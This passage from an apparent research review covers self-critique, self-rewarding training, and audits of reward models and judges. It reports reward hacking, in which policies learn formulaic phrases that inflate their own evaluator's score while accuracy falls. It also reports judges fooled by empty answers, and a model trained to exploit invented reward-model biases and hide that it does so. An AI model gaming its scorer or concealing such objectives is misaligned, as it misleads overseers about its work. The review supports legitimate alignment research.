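In *Reflect*, the model rates its own answer from 1 to 5 on each principle and rewrites it if any rating is below 3. The tests used 500 prompts from each of two collections designed to provoke bad answers, and each collection had its own list of principles. GPT-4.1 then judged how often the answers violated a principle.

| Model | SafeRLHF prompts, before and after | HH-RLHF prompts, before and after |
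|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.7% → 3.5% | 10.4% → 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.3% → 13.3% | 16.9% → 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% → 2.9% | 13.8% → 7.7% |

The models already had the principles in their prompts when they wrote the "before" answers, so the improvement comes from checking and rewriting. Fifty human raters agreed with GPT-4.1 about violations 89% of the time on one list and 81% on the other, about as often as they agreed with each other.

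Some of the principles were deliberately unusual, such as "Include a historical parallel from a non-Western context". A model can check whether its answer contains such a parallel much more easily than it can judge whether an argument is sound, so these results are most informative about requirements that are easy to check in the text.

Repeated revision also helps less when the first answer is already good. *Reflect* compares its method with an adaptation of Self-Refine, an earlier method, using GPT-4.1 mini. On the SafeRLHF principles, full Self-Refine reduced violations to 1.4%, compared with 3.5% for Reflect, but used 5.6 times as many tokens. On a simple list of principles asking for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the model violated a principle only 0.27% of the time before any revision. Reflect lowered this to 0.20%, while Self-Refine raised it to 0.53%. Rates this low depend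 on a handful of answers, so the increase is only weak evidence that needless revision does harm.

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini on the rewritten answers raised its average rating from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5 with no principles in the prompt. But running Reflect on a fine-tuned model could give worse results than running it on an ordinary one, which is a possible sign of gaming. *Reflect* suggests that the fine-tuned models had learned to imitate the form of a good answer and mention principles by name, so the self-check passed answers that needed rewriting. The paper did not test this explanation.

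Pan and colleagues reported in 2024 that when a model repeatedly refined its text in response to its own ratings, those ratings rose but human ratings did not. A developer who looked only at the model's ratings would have thought the text was improving.

*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025), a preprint by a single independent researcher, reports on 144 sequences in which GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku or Gemini 2.0 Flash was asked to improve its own answer ten times. The tasks covered arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. Half of the sequences included one outside check, such as a calculation, at the third step. Without the check, the edit distance between successive versions, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh. In the sequences with the check, the distance rose from 0.148 to 0.190 immediately after it.

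These numbers are weak evidence that self-criticism fails, because they measure how much the text changes, and a model that has found the right answer should stop changing it. The instructions also told the models to add no new information except at the outside check, which would reduce the changes. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly, which is more relevant, but the paper describes this result only briefly. All three models were small and are now old.

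DeVilling also argues that without new evidence even a perfect reasoner could only rephrase its answer. This overlooks the value of further computation. Someone who multiplies 37 by 48 in their head and then on paper may well find a mistake without learning anything new about the outside world. Self-checking can help a model in the same way when it knows enough to recognize an error in its first attempt.

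### Training a model to agree with itself

Using a score to select outputs leaves the model unchanged, but training on the score can teach the model to increase it. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a method from 2025, samples many answers to an unlabeled question, treats the most common one (the majority vote) as correct, and rewards the samples that match it.

Rewarding a model for matching the majority vote among its own answers pushes it towards giving its most common answer every time, whether that answer is right or wrong. A model that always gives the same answer to a question earns the full reward, even if it answers "0" to every question. Shafayat and colleagues reported in 2025 that training on majority votes does collapse if it goes on for long enough.

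Internal coherence maximization, from Wen and colleagues (2025), searches for a set of labels instead of rewarding one answer at a time. Qiu and colleagues describe it as hill climbing on mutual predictability, which measures how well each answer follows from all the others. They report that the method matched fine-tuning on correct labels, but the score takes so much computation that the method is limited to tasks with a few possible answers, such as multiple choice. The match shows that the most predictable labels were largely correct on the tasks tested, but we can't assume the same for other tasks.

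Qiu and colleagues tested their own coherence score on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's free-form answers to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. In each of 100 runs, the model answered 100 problems. The program then revised the answers 40 times, each time keeping some of the current answers as examples in the prompt and resampling the rest. This repeatedly pushed the answers to agree, so they gradually adapted to one another while the model's weights stayed fixed.

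In the best setting, which kept a quarter of the answers each time, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. In a separate test on 200 new questions, it rose from roughly 30% to 40%. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model, so the method may have recovered an ability that a better prompt would also have brought out. Meta's figure isn't directly comparable with these results, because the prompts and scoring differ.

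The paper also reports a peak accuracy of 45.9%, but this is the average of each run's best round. Finding that round requires the correct answers, and the best of 40 noisy measurements will usually exceed the last one even if the model has not got worse. The best round came at about round 20 on average, but it varied widely between runs. The reported error implies a standard deviation of 16 rounds, more than the 12 expected if the best round fell at random. Many runs must therefore have peaked near the beginning or the end, so stopping every run at round 20 would catch few of them near their peak.

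In an earlier, less stable version of the procedure, the answers sometimes converged on a narrow set that was coherent but performed badly. Qiu and colleagues reduced the problem by drawing half of the new answers under the original prompt, which kept the process near its starting point, much as a KL penalty does.

### Comparing coherence with a judge's score

In a separate experiment, Qiu and colleagues tested whether a very weak model could recognize deception by comparing several solutions. They had GPT-5 write both honest and "incorrect but convincing" solutions to small groups of related applied mathematics problems. Qwen3-0.6B, which is far too small to follow the mathematics, then scored both kinds.

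One score added up the log-probabilities that the small model gave to each solution separately. The other measured how much more probable the solutions became when the model saw them together. If five solutions have a total log-probability of −500 bits separately and −450 bits together, the second score is 50. The deceptive solutions scored lower on the second score, as they should, but higher on the first.

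Qiu and colleagues call the first measure "LLM-as-a-Judge", but it measures how predictable a text is rather than the model's verdict on whether it is correct. The experiment therefore doesn't show that coherence beats a judge model that reads a solution and gives a reasoned rating. Qiu and colleagues also note that the deception was artificial, because it came from a direct instruction to deceive. They argue that being plausible across many related contexts amounts to telling the truth. A liar who prepares one consistent false story for all the questions would be a counterexample, but the experiment did not include one.

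The third experiment compared different versions of the Qwen3 models as the source of the coherence score. Scores from larger plain pretrained models tracked the LMArena ratings of eight other models more closely than scores from smaller ones. Increasing size helped least for models trained on human preferences, and models trained to reason fell in between. LMArena ratings reflect which answers people prefer, so this is indirect evidence about truth, and eight models is a small sample.

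### Training on the model's own verdict

A program can also ask the model to judge its own answers instead of counting agreement among them. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, an early example from 2024, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts per round and rated each answer 11 times on a five-point scale. Training then favored highly rated answers over poorly rated ones, with an adjustment to discourage long answers. In the first two of the four rounds, the model also compared pairs of its own judgments and trained on the winners.

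The model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 is also the judge, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. When the model was not trained on its own judgments, the rate reached 35.5%. An initial stage used human rankings to teach the model to judge, and that stage alone raised the win rate to 25.5%.

The judge soon became less useful. When the model compared two judgments of the same answer, it preferred the one with the higher rating 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. Its average rating for answers from the original Llama model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, although that model had not changed. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that ratings near the maximum made further improvements hard to detect and that a growing preference for whichever judgment came first hindered a third round of judge training.

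The judge was never very accurate when measured against GPT-4. On 170 pairs of answers, its agreement with GPT-4 rose from 56% to 57%. On pairs it had picked as the best and worst of seven, agreement rose from 56% to 64%. The writer can therefore improve without a judge that decides close comparisons accurately. Training used the best- and worst-rated of seven answers and averaged many ratings, which removes some random error.

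*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* shows both the gain and the collapse in one experiment. Its main model, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved GSM8K problems and evaluated its own solutions. The reward for each solution was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "Yes" when prompted with "Is the answer correct?" Because the policy and the evaluator were the same network, training changed both.

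The training algorithm compares six solutions to the same problem. If two have a "Yes" probability of 0.9 and four have 0.3, their rewards are −0.11 and −1.20, and the average of the six is −0.84. The first two are 0.73 above the average and become more probable, while the other four are 0.37 below it and become less probable. Because only differences from the average matter, an error that raises all six rewards equally cancels, and the danger comes from errors that favor some solutions over others.

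Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, close to the result of otherwise identical training that rewarded correct answers. Some of the initial rise may reflect formatting, because the program counted a correct answer as wrong unless the model put it in a marked box. But the run that rewarded correct answers could gain from formatting in the same way, so the match between the two is good evidence that the model's verdicts were informative at first.

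When training continued far beyond this point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write solutions that its own evaluator rated highly. They were formulaic, repeated the final answer, and included phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Training still collapsed when the experimenters averaged the log-probabilities from the model itself and three frozen models from other families. This failure is more serious than it may appear, because one very low probability sharply lowers an average of logarithms. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and one gives it 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 0.31. The tricks that survived must therefore have rarely received a very low probability from any of the four.

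The model's own judgment could also correct a fault in the labels. In another experiment, the training prompts included the correct answer, and at test time the experimenters replaced it with a random one. Models trained on labels or on the question "Is the answer correct?" had largely learned to justify whatever answer the prompt supplied. A model trained instead on the question of whether the solution led logically from the problem to an answer, even a wrong one, solved more than 80% of the problems despite the false answers.

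Combining labels with self-judgment gave a less clear result. The task was to answer questions from a supplied text, even if the text contradicted common knowledge. On 300 such questions, the untrained model scored 28.2%. Training on labels from other reading tests raised this to 61.8%, and adding the model's own verdict on whether the text supported the answer raised it to 70.4%. But adding the verdict lowered average accuracy on the reading tests used for training from 62.1% to 57.0%. Nearly two-thirds of that loss came from one test, DROP, where accuracy fell by half.

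### Learning to revise

In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out Reflect's cycle of drafting, criticism and revision in a single response. Each model first learned to imitate examples in which GPT-4.1 wrote the critiques and revisions. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model if a judge preferred its revision to its draft, and also if the judge preferred its draft to the untrained model's answer. Without the second comparison, a model could make its revisions look good by writing bad drafts. They tested five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on principles that had not appeared in training.

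When GPT models were the judges during training, the five trained models beat their untrained versions prompted with the principles in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons. They beat a modified version of Reflect in 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons. In this version, the untrained model reasons briefly about which principles its draft could meet better, then decides whether to keep or revise it, instead of rating the draft on each principle. Claude Opus 4.8, which is from a different model family, judged these comparisons.

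For one model, Tulu 3 8B, Bell and colleagues replaced the training judge with the untrained Tulu model:

| Training of Tulu 3 8B | Wins against principles in the prompt | Wins against modified Reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 78.2% | 64.4% |
| Imitation, then its untrained version as judge | 89.2% | 79.7% |
| Imitation, then a stronger judge | 94.7% | 86.9% |

This stage improved the small model about two-thirds as much when it judged its own outputs as when a stronger model judged them. This version still depended on GPT-4.1's examples because it started from the imitation stage, although Bell and colleagues call it self-supervised. The result shows that a small model's own judgments can improve it further once a stronger model has shown it the procedure.

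The trained models' final answers averaged 568 tokens, twice as long as modified Reflect's, and the judge could have favored them for their length. But the win rates changed little when Bell and colleagues looked only at comparisons in which the trained model's answer was shorter. For some models, part of the advantage came from revising more often. When both methods revised their drafts, Olmo 3 7B's win rate against modified Reflect fell from 66.8% to 55.0%, with a margin of error that included 50%.

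In a check with 162 human raters, the majority preferred the trained Tulu model's answers in about 85% of comparisons, while Claude Opus 4.8 preferred them in 91%. Bell and colleagues say the gap could reflect a slight bias in the judge. They caution that their results can't rule out reward hacking in which the final answer doesn't follow from the written reasoning.

### Why the gains stop

Self-agreement works as a score only if the model favors right answers over wrong ones, but the model doesn't have to get most questions right on its first attempt. Qwen3-4B-Base started at 30% on GSM8K and Llama-3.2-1B at 25%, and both improved. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, changing the evaluator affected accuracy less than changing the model being trained, which fits the idea that checking school mathematics is easier than doing it. If a model has a consistent misconception, it is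 likely to repeat it when checking answers. None of these experiments trained a model on questions chosen because it usually got them wrong, which would be the most direct test.

Before training, a developer could label a few hundred questions and check how often the model's most common answer, or its highest-rated one, is correct. A good result would justify some training, but it would be weak evidence about the later stages, because the policy gradually produces text on which nobody has tested the evaluator.

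A frozen judge can't drift as the judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* did, but the policy can still learn to exploit its weaknesses. In the GSM8K experiments, it made little difference whether the judge was a frozen or a changing copy of Qwen, and accuracy peaked and then declined under two other frozen judges, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3. The self-judged Tulu model improved with a frozen judge, but Bell and colleagues do not report results from much longer training.

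Stopping early avoids the collapse, but the developer needs some correct answers to see when accuracy begins to fall. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* found a better use for those answers, which was to show them to the evaluator before it gave its verdict on a small share of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable through extended training when this was done for 10% of problems, and declined only slightly when it was done for 1%.

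The logarithm in the reward may help explain why giving the evaluator the correct answer on so few problems was enough. Suppose the evaluator gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90 for an honest solution and 0.99 for a wrong one full of empty assurances. The wrong solution then earns about 0.10 more reward. When the evaluator is given the correct answer, it might lower the wrong solution's probability to one in 100,000, which reduces the reward by about 11.5. If that happens on 1% of problems, the average loss is 0.115, slightly more than the gain. If the reward were the plain probability, the loss could never exceed 1 on any problem, or 0.01 on average, so writing such wrong solutions would still raise the average reward.

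## Audits of scorers

Developers audit a scorer by giving it chosen texts and examining its ratings for flaws. If they instead wait for a policy to exploit the flaws, they find them late and at some expense. The simplest audits count how often the scorer picks the best of several answers. Others change one feature of a text to see how the score changes, or search for the texts that get the highest and lowest scores.

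### Benchmarks for reward models

A benchmark for reward models is a collection of prompts with answers whose relative quality is known. *RewardBench* (2024) was the first such benchmark and has about 3,000 prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a better and a worse answer. A scorer gets a prompt right if it rates the better answer higher, so random guessing gives an average accuracy of 50%.

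*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the RewardBench test. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In five of the six subjects, the scorer must pick the one correct answer from four, so guessing earns 25%. A scorer that rates the correct answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time would rate it above all three only 73% of the time, if its errors were independent. The format alone therefore lowers scores, and leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version.

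The answer key is more reliable for some subjects than for others. For instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", a program checks whether each answer complies. For factual questions, Malik and colleagues kept a label when two judge models agreed on it, and spot-checked the results. If both judges made the same mistake, the wrong label could have ended up in the key.

The sixth subject, ties, covers questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A scorer should rate every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be wider than the spread among the right answers. If a scorer gives "red" 3.0, "green" 1.5 and "brown" 1.0, the order is correct, but the two right answers are further apart than "green" and "brown". Training on those scores would mostly teach a policy to say "red".

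The highest average in the paper was 84.1%, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. It got 98.4% on recognizing on-topic answers but only 66.3% on precise instructions. (The paper's introduction puts leading models below 40% on precise instructions, which its own table contradicts.)

RM-Bench tests whether style outweighs substance. As *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* describes it, the benchmark is meant to expose scorers that miss small errors or fall for a polished style. On its hard set, the wrong answer is the better presented one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) collects results for older and newer reward models, including these:

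| Reward model | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 42.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 56.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 93.5% |

The first model did worse than chance on the hard set, so presentation often determined its ratings. The last model rarely made that mistake. Size doesn't explain the improvement, since the best scorer has 8 billion parameters, compared with Nemotron's 340 billion.

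It is hard to tell how much of this progress would carry over to new text. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that the developers of one popular reward model had to remove 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the ones Malik's team built, which may mean that some developers had tuned their models to the first version.

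JudgeBench has 620 pairs of answers and, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), emphasizes factual and logical correctness over taste. In a researcher's post titled *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, the last model in the table scores 82% on it, slightly above the 80.9% listed for o3-mini-high. o3-mini-high is a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before each verdict, while the reward model needs about as much computation as writing one token. Either a small network has learned to spot faulty reasoning with so little computation, or it has learned something about how people build these tests. The second explanation seems at least as likely, and only testing the model on new questions could settle it.

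*OSReward* (2026) tests how well judge models can tell whether an AI system has completed a task on a computer. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge at 89.7%, just below the 90% that the paper describes as a common threshold for using a judge in training. A different judge scored highest on balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on successful attempts and the accuracy on failed ones. If 80% of attempts fail, a judge that always answers "failed" is 80% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%.

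### Does a higher score mean a more useful scorer?

A reward model's benchmark score seems to predict how well it works in best-of-n selection, at least over a wide range of scorer quality. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests. The average accuracy of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2. But the 113 included many weak scorers, so the correlation is little help in choosing between two good ones.

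In training, a scorer's benchmark score is much less closely related to the quality of the results. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a policy called Tulu 3 8B SFT by reinforcement learning. The scorers with the lowest benchmark scores produced poor policies, but those with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Results dropped sharply when the scorer and the policy came from different lines of models. Even a scorer built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did badly, although it and Tulu descend from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top scorer's training recipe to their own model rather than download the scorer.

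In other comparisons too, a scorer's benchmark score was a poor guide to how well it worked in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of its time, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the quality of the policies trained with them. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a scorer's bias toward long outputs mattered more than its RewardBench score. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same policy with each of two judge models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar results on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. One pair of judges can't show how often this happens, but it does show that benchmark accuracy doesn't rule out overoptimization.

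Pairwise accuracy counts all errors equally, but selection depends mostly on errors among the top-scored outputs. Suppose two scorers rank a base model's outputs perfectly except for 1% of them. Scorer A puts the best 1% at the bottom, and scorer B puts the worst 1% at the top. Each misorders 2% of random pairs, so both are 98% accurate. Given 100 candidates, scorer A's choice averages the 98th percentile of true quality, almost as good as a perfect scorer's. Scorer B picks an output from the worst 1% about 63% of the time, and its choice averages the 37th percentile, which is worse than the 50th percentile expected from picking at random.

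Random pairs rarely include the outputs that distinguish the two scorers. Having people check the policy's own top-scored outputs, as suggested for HedgeTune, would reveal the difference.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, argues that some of the pairs a scorer misorders do no harm in training and a few even help. It therefore changes the accuracy measure to weight errors by their likely effect on the policy. The weighted accuracy usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether scorers can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate more closely with results from both best-of-n and training than those of earlier benchmarks do.

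The spread of a scorer's ratings matters too, according to work by Razin and colleagues that Malik and colleagues cite. If a scorer ranks all answers correctly but gives them nearly the same score, it passes a benchmark and still provides a weak training signal.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Benchmarks use answers that someone chose in advance. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) instead tested every single-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Ten open reward models each scored every token in their vocabulary as the reply, including word fragments, computer code and emoji. The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for scorers built on Meta's Llama 3 models and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

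Even scorers from the same developer ranked words differently. One, built on Gemma, put variants of "love" near the top, along with "wonder", "hope" and the obscure word "sonder". The other, built on Llama, put "freedom" first. The Gemma scorer's lowest-ranked items were mostly violent words and slurs, while the Llama scorer's were mostly fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues think such words appear mainly in the rejected answers of the training data, so the scorers learned to give the words themselves low scores.

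One audit compared the scorers with people, using about 1.8 million votes from a website where visitors see two things, people or concepts and choose which to rank higher. On average, a scorer ordered a pair of items the same way as the visitors about 64% of the time, and two scorers agreed with each other about 78% of the time. (These percentages are converted from rank correlations of 0.29 and 0.55.) Visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th out of some 7,500 items, while the scorers ranked it 6,591st on average. The visitors are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, but those differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

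All ten scorers gave most tokens similar low scores and a few tokens much higher ones. The gap in scores between mildly positive and very positive words was larger than the gap between mildly negative and very negative words. The scorers agreed less with the website's visitors on the 100 items the visitors ranked lowest than on the 100 they ranked highest. The visitors ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the scorers ranked it well above last place.

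When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, the scorers gave negative words higher scores and, on average, distinguished more finely among them than among positive words. So the scorers distinguish most finely among answers that suit the question. Christian and colleagues suggest that labelers may contribute to this because they usually pick which answer is better and seldom which is worse. This is a weakness in a scorer meant to prevent harm. If all the candidates are bad, a useless answer and a dangerous one may differ only slightly in score, and the exponential formula turns small differences in score into small changes in probability.

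Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. The paper reports that this effect survived an adjustment for how positive each word is, but the adjusted effect was statistically significant in eight of the ten scorers for "worst", five for "greatest" and only two for "best".

One-word answers are unusual, so Christian and colleagues also searched for longer ones by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise the score. The Gemma scorer gave "LOVE" alone 4.56, and the search raised this to 9.05 by putting the word between the asterisks that mark bold text. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that difference predicts that people would prefer the version with asterisks 99% of the time.

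### Values that come from the base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" suggested that scorers keep some of the biases of the language models they are built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this with 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "friends" and "love", concern relationships. Scorers built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than scorers built on Gemma did. The difference was moderate. Even the Llama scorers had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-ranked words, 3.7 against 2.3 on average, while the Gemma scorers had 5 communion words and no agency words.

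The same difference was present in the language models before any reward training. To show this, Christian and colleagues compared pairs of language models using the kind of score found in DPO, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A raw ratio gives absurd results for tokens that neither model would write. A token with a probability of one in a billion under one model and one in a million under the other gets a score of 6.9. They therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities:

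score = ½ × (p + q) × log(q/p)

where p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. The junk token's score drops almost to zero, while a word with p = 0.2 and q = 0.6 gets 0.44. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes, and the gap tended to grow with size.

Since released scorers differ in many ways, Christian and colleagues also trained their own, using identical data and settings and changing only the starting model. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between scorers built on Llama and Gemma narrowed during the first third of training and then held steady. On another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to offset most of the gap. Many developers can obtain that much data, so the bias is easier to reduce than the paper's abstract implies. But scorers built on a third family, Qwen, remained distinct after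 100,000 comparisons, and the experiments tracked only two kinds of value.

These findings complicate the advice to build the scorer from the same model as the policy. If a scorer inherits some of the base model's preferences, reweighting counts them twice, once in the base model's probabilities and again in the score. A scorer from another family would avoid that, but in Malik and colleagues' experiments it would probably have trained a worse policy.

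### Looking for features and contradictions

An auditor can also ask which features of a text raise its score. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) did this for a small reward model with 435 million parameters, trained on a public set of 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labeled every text for 19 features, and a regression estimated how many points each feature added or removed. Harmlessness added 2.09 points, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. Eloquence added 0.81, although nobody had set out to reward it. An earlier version of the scorer, not trained on these comparisons, added 1.40 points for eloquence and subtracted 0.85 for harmlessness, so the training had mostly worked.

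Even so, the trained scorer disagreed with the human choice on 26% of the pairs it had learned from, including 8% on which the earlier version had matched the human choice. Rewriting texts in a more positive tone made such disagreements more likely. Some of the disagreements may be due to labelers' mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the labelers on 86% of the pairs where both versions of the scorer matched them, but on only 34% of the pairs where neither version did. The scorer and GPT-4 Turbo might instead have misjudged what people wanted in the same way, and the percentages alone can't distinguish these explanations.

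Revel and colleagues had to list the features in advance. The search that Pathmanathan and Huang describe in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* needs no list, because the scorer guides it. The search starts with a policy trained to give harmless answers. At each step, it takes the policy's most likely next tokens and picks one that lowers the score while keeping the text fluent. If the finished answer is still harmless but scores below the harmful answer in the original pair, the score is inconsistent with the scorer's own ordering of that pair. In their example, the search turns a warning that making a bomb is dangerous into the same warning with some words in capitals. A second search, with a policy trained on reversed preferences, looks for harmful answers with high scores.

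Random edits and prompts based on known features also found harmful answers that the scorer overrated, but they mostly failed to find good answers that it underrated. The guided search found both, and it also showed that scorers built on Qwen had a weakness involving other languages that those built on Mistral did not share. Pathmanathan and Huang then added the failures to the training data and report that the new scorers withstood changes such as misspelling and padding 35% to 45% better on average. The method's weak point is its assumption that a well-trained policy's answer is still good after the search has changed its wording. They checked this with another language model, Gemini, so some of the answers counted as underrated may have deserved their low scores.

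### Biases of judge models

Judge models have a problem that most reward models avoid, because a judge often reads two answers together and may favor one for its position. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) shows each pair of legal answers to the judge twice, in both orders, and averages the results. A judge that always picks the first answer then gets 50%, as it should, but so does a judge that guesses. Qin and colleagues used a stricter count that requires the right verdict in both orders, which would give the first judge zero and the guesser 25%. Swapping the order stops a judge from systematically favoring one position, but when the two verdicts conflict, the result is a tie and the developer still doesn't know which answer is better.

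A single accuracy figure can hide other biases. RewardBench's harder chat questions include pairs in which the better answer is the less flattering one, and RM-Bench includes pairs in which it is the plainer one. A judge that favors flattery could still do well overall by getting the other questions right. A tester can measure bias toward answers that agree with the user by keeping a factual answer fixed and changing only the user's stated view. Testing for length bias takes more care because a longer answer may contain more useful content, so the added text has to be padding.

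Judge models also tend to favor their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models could often tell their own text from that of others and rated it higher. A model's text may deserve the higher rating, so a test for bias has to control for quality. One way is to use questions with known answers and compare how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one with how often it prefers a third model's wrong answer to a right one. If the rates are 30% and 20%, the difference suggests that the judge is biased toward its own answers.

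The extra ten points could still come from either favoritism or shared error, since a model that has learned a falsehood will both write it and approve of it, whoever the author is. The tester can separate these causes by comparing the judge's ratings of two texts that reach the same wrong conclusion, one written by the judge and one by a different model. If the ratings are equal, the judge shares the error but doesn't favor its own style. A developer can have another model paraphrase the answers, which may remove the cues of style, but only a judge with different knowledge will catch a shared mistake. Models trained on one another's outputs can share both style and mistakes.

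*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reported that judge models asked to check an answer against a known solution often accepted answers with no content, such as a single punctuation mark or a stock phrase announcing that reasoning was about to begin. A benchmark of plausible answers would not reveal this failure.

### Errors that a policy can reach, and errors that nobody tested

A bias does damage only if selection or training reaches the texts that trigger it. One of the longer answers that Christian and colleagues found in 2025 was a jumble of about 20 tokens that scored 9.68. If a base model gave each of those tokens a probability of one in a thousand, it would write the jumble once in 10⁶⁰ attempts, so in practice best-of-n would never return it. A bias toward a stock opening phrase is a greater risk because language models often write such phrases. An auditor can estimate the risk by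 computing the base model's probability for each failure. Training makes the estimate less reliable because it can raise the probability of an unlikely text in many small steps, if each step earns a little more reward. Finding out which biases policies actually pick up requires training experiments.

Conversely, an audit can miss an error in an area it didn't test. In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer to recognize some kinds of harm but not others. It correctly gave a low score to advice on grooming trafficking victims, a kind of harm included in its training. But it gave a high score, 3.91, to instructions for secretly dumping toxic chemicals, because its training had not included environmental damage. An audit that tested only the kinds of harm in the scorer's training would have missed this error.

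A scorer that does well on one kind of test may do badly on another. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* makes this point about social bias, which standard benchmarks largely omit. It compares only five reward models, and two of them have related training data, so a bias shared by those two is weaker evidence of a general pattern than one shared by unrelated models.

Liu and colleagues propose a way to choose which answers to review without using any labels. For each answer, they compare the scorer's rating with the base model's log-probability, both expressed as standard deviations from the average for that prompt. An answer with a rating 2 deviations above average and a log-probability 1.5 deviations below average has a conflict score of 3.5. People then review the answers with the highest conflict scores. Liu and colleagues assume that agreement between the two models is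 mostly safe because the base model is strong. But if the scorer inherited a mistaken preference from the base model, the two would agree, so the affected answers would have low conflict scores and be reviewed last.

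## Experiments on what a model learns from a flawed scorer

Training experiments can show which of a scorer's errors a policy learns, and what else it learns along with them. With best-of-n, a developer who finds that the scorer overrates flattery can remove the scorer, and the base model then writes exactly as it did before. But training on the same score changes the policy's weights, which it uses for every prompt, including kinds that the scorer never rated.

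A single training step shows how the effect can spread. The algorithm makes each candidate more or less probable according to A, the amount by which its score exceeds the group's average. Let B be some other behavior, such as how strongly the policy tends to flatter users in a different kind of conversation. To a first approximation, the step changes B in proportion to

sum over candidates c of A(c) × k(c)

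where k(c) is how much B rises when training makes candidate c more probable. Suppose four candidates have A values of 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. If their k values are 0.02, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.02, the sum is 0.05 and flattery increases. If the k values are 0.01, −0.02, −0.02 and 0.01, the sum is zero. The candidates need not contain any flattery themselves. The scorer only has to favor the ones that happen to move the weights in that direction.

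To study such side effects, researchers plant a flaw in the scoring, so that they know what the training rewarded.

### A model that knows its scorer's biases

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write responses that reward models score highly, even when those scores are wrong. They invented 52 reward model biases, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate, country names followed by the population in brackets, and responses that recommend movies. They first taught the model about the biases through synthetic documents, then trained it to exploit most of them, and finally trained it to hide that it was doing so.

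Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3.3 70B. Their model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a classifier counted how many of the relevant biases each answer exploited. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest. They left five biases out of this stage, but the model exploited those more often afterwards too. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers generalized less well to the five biases.

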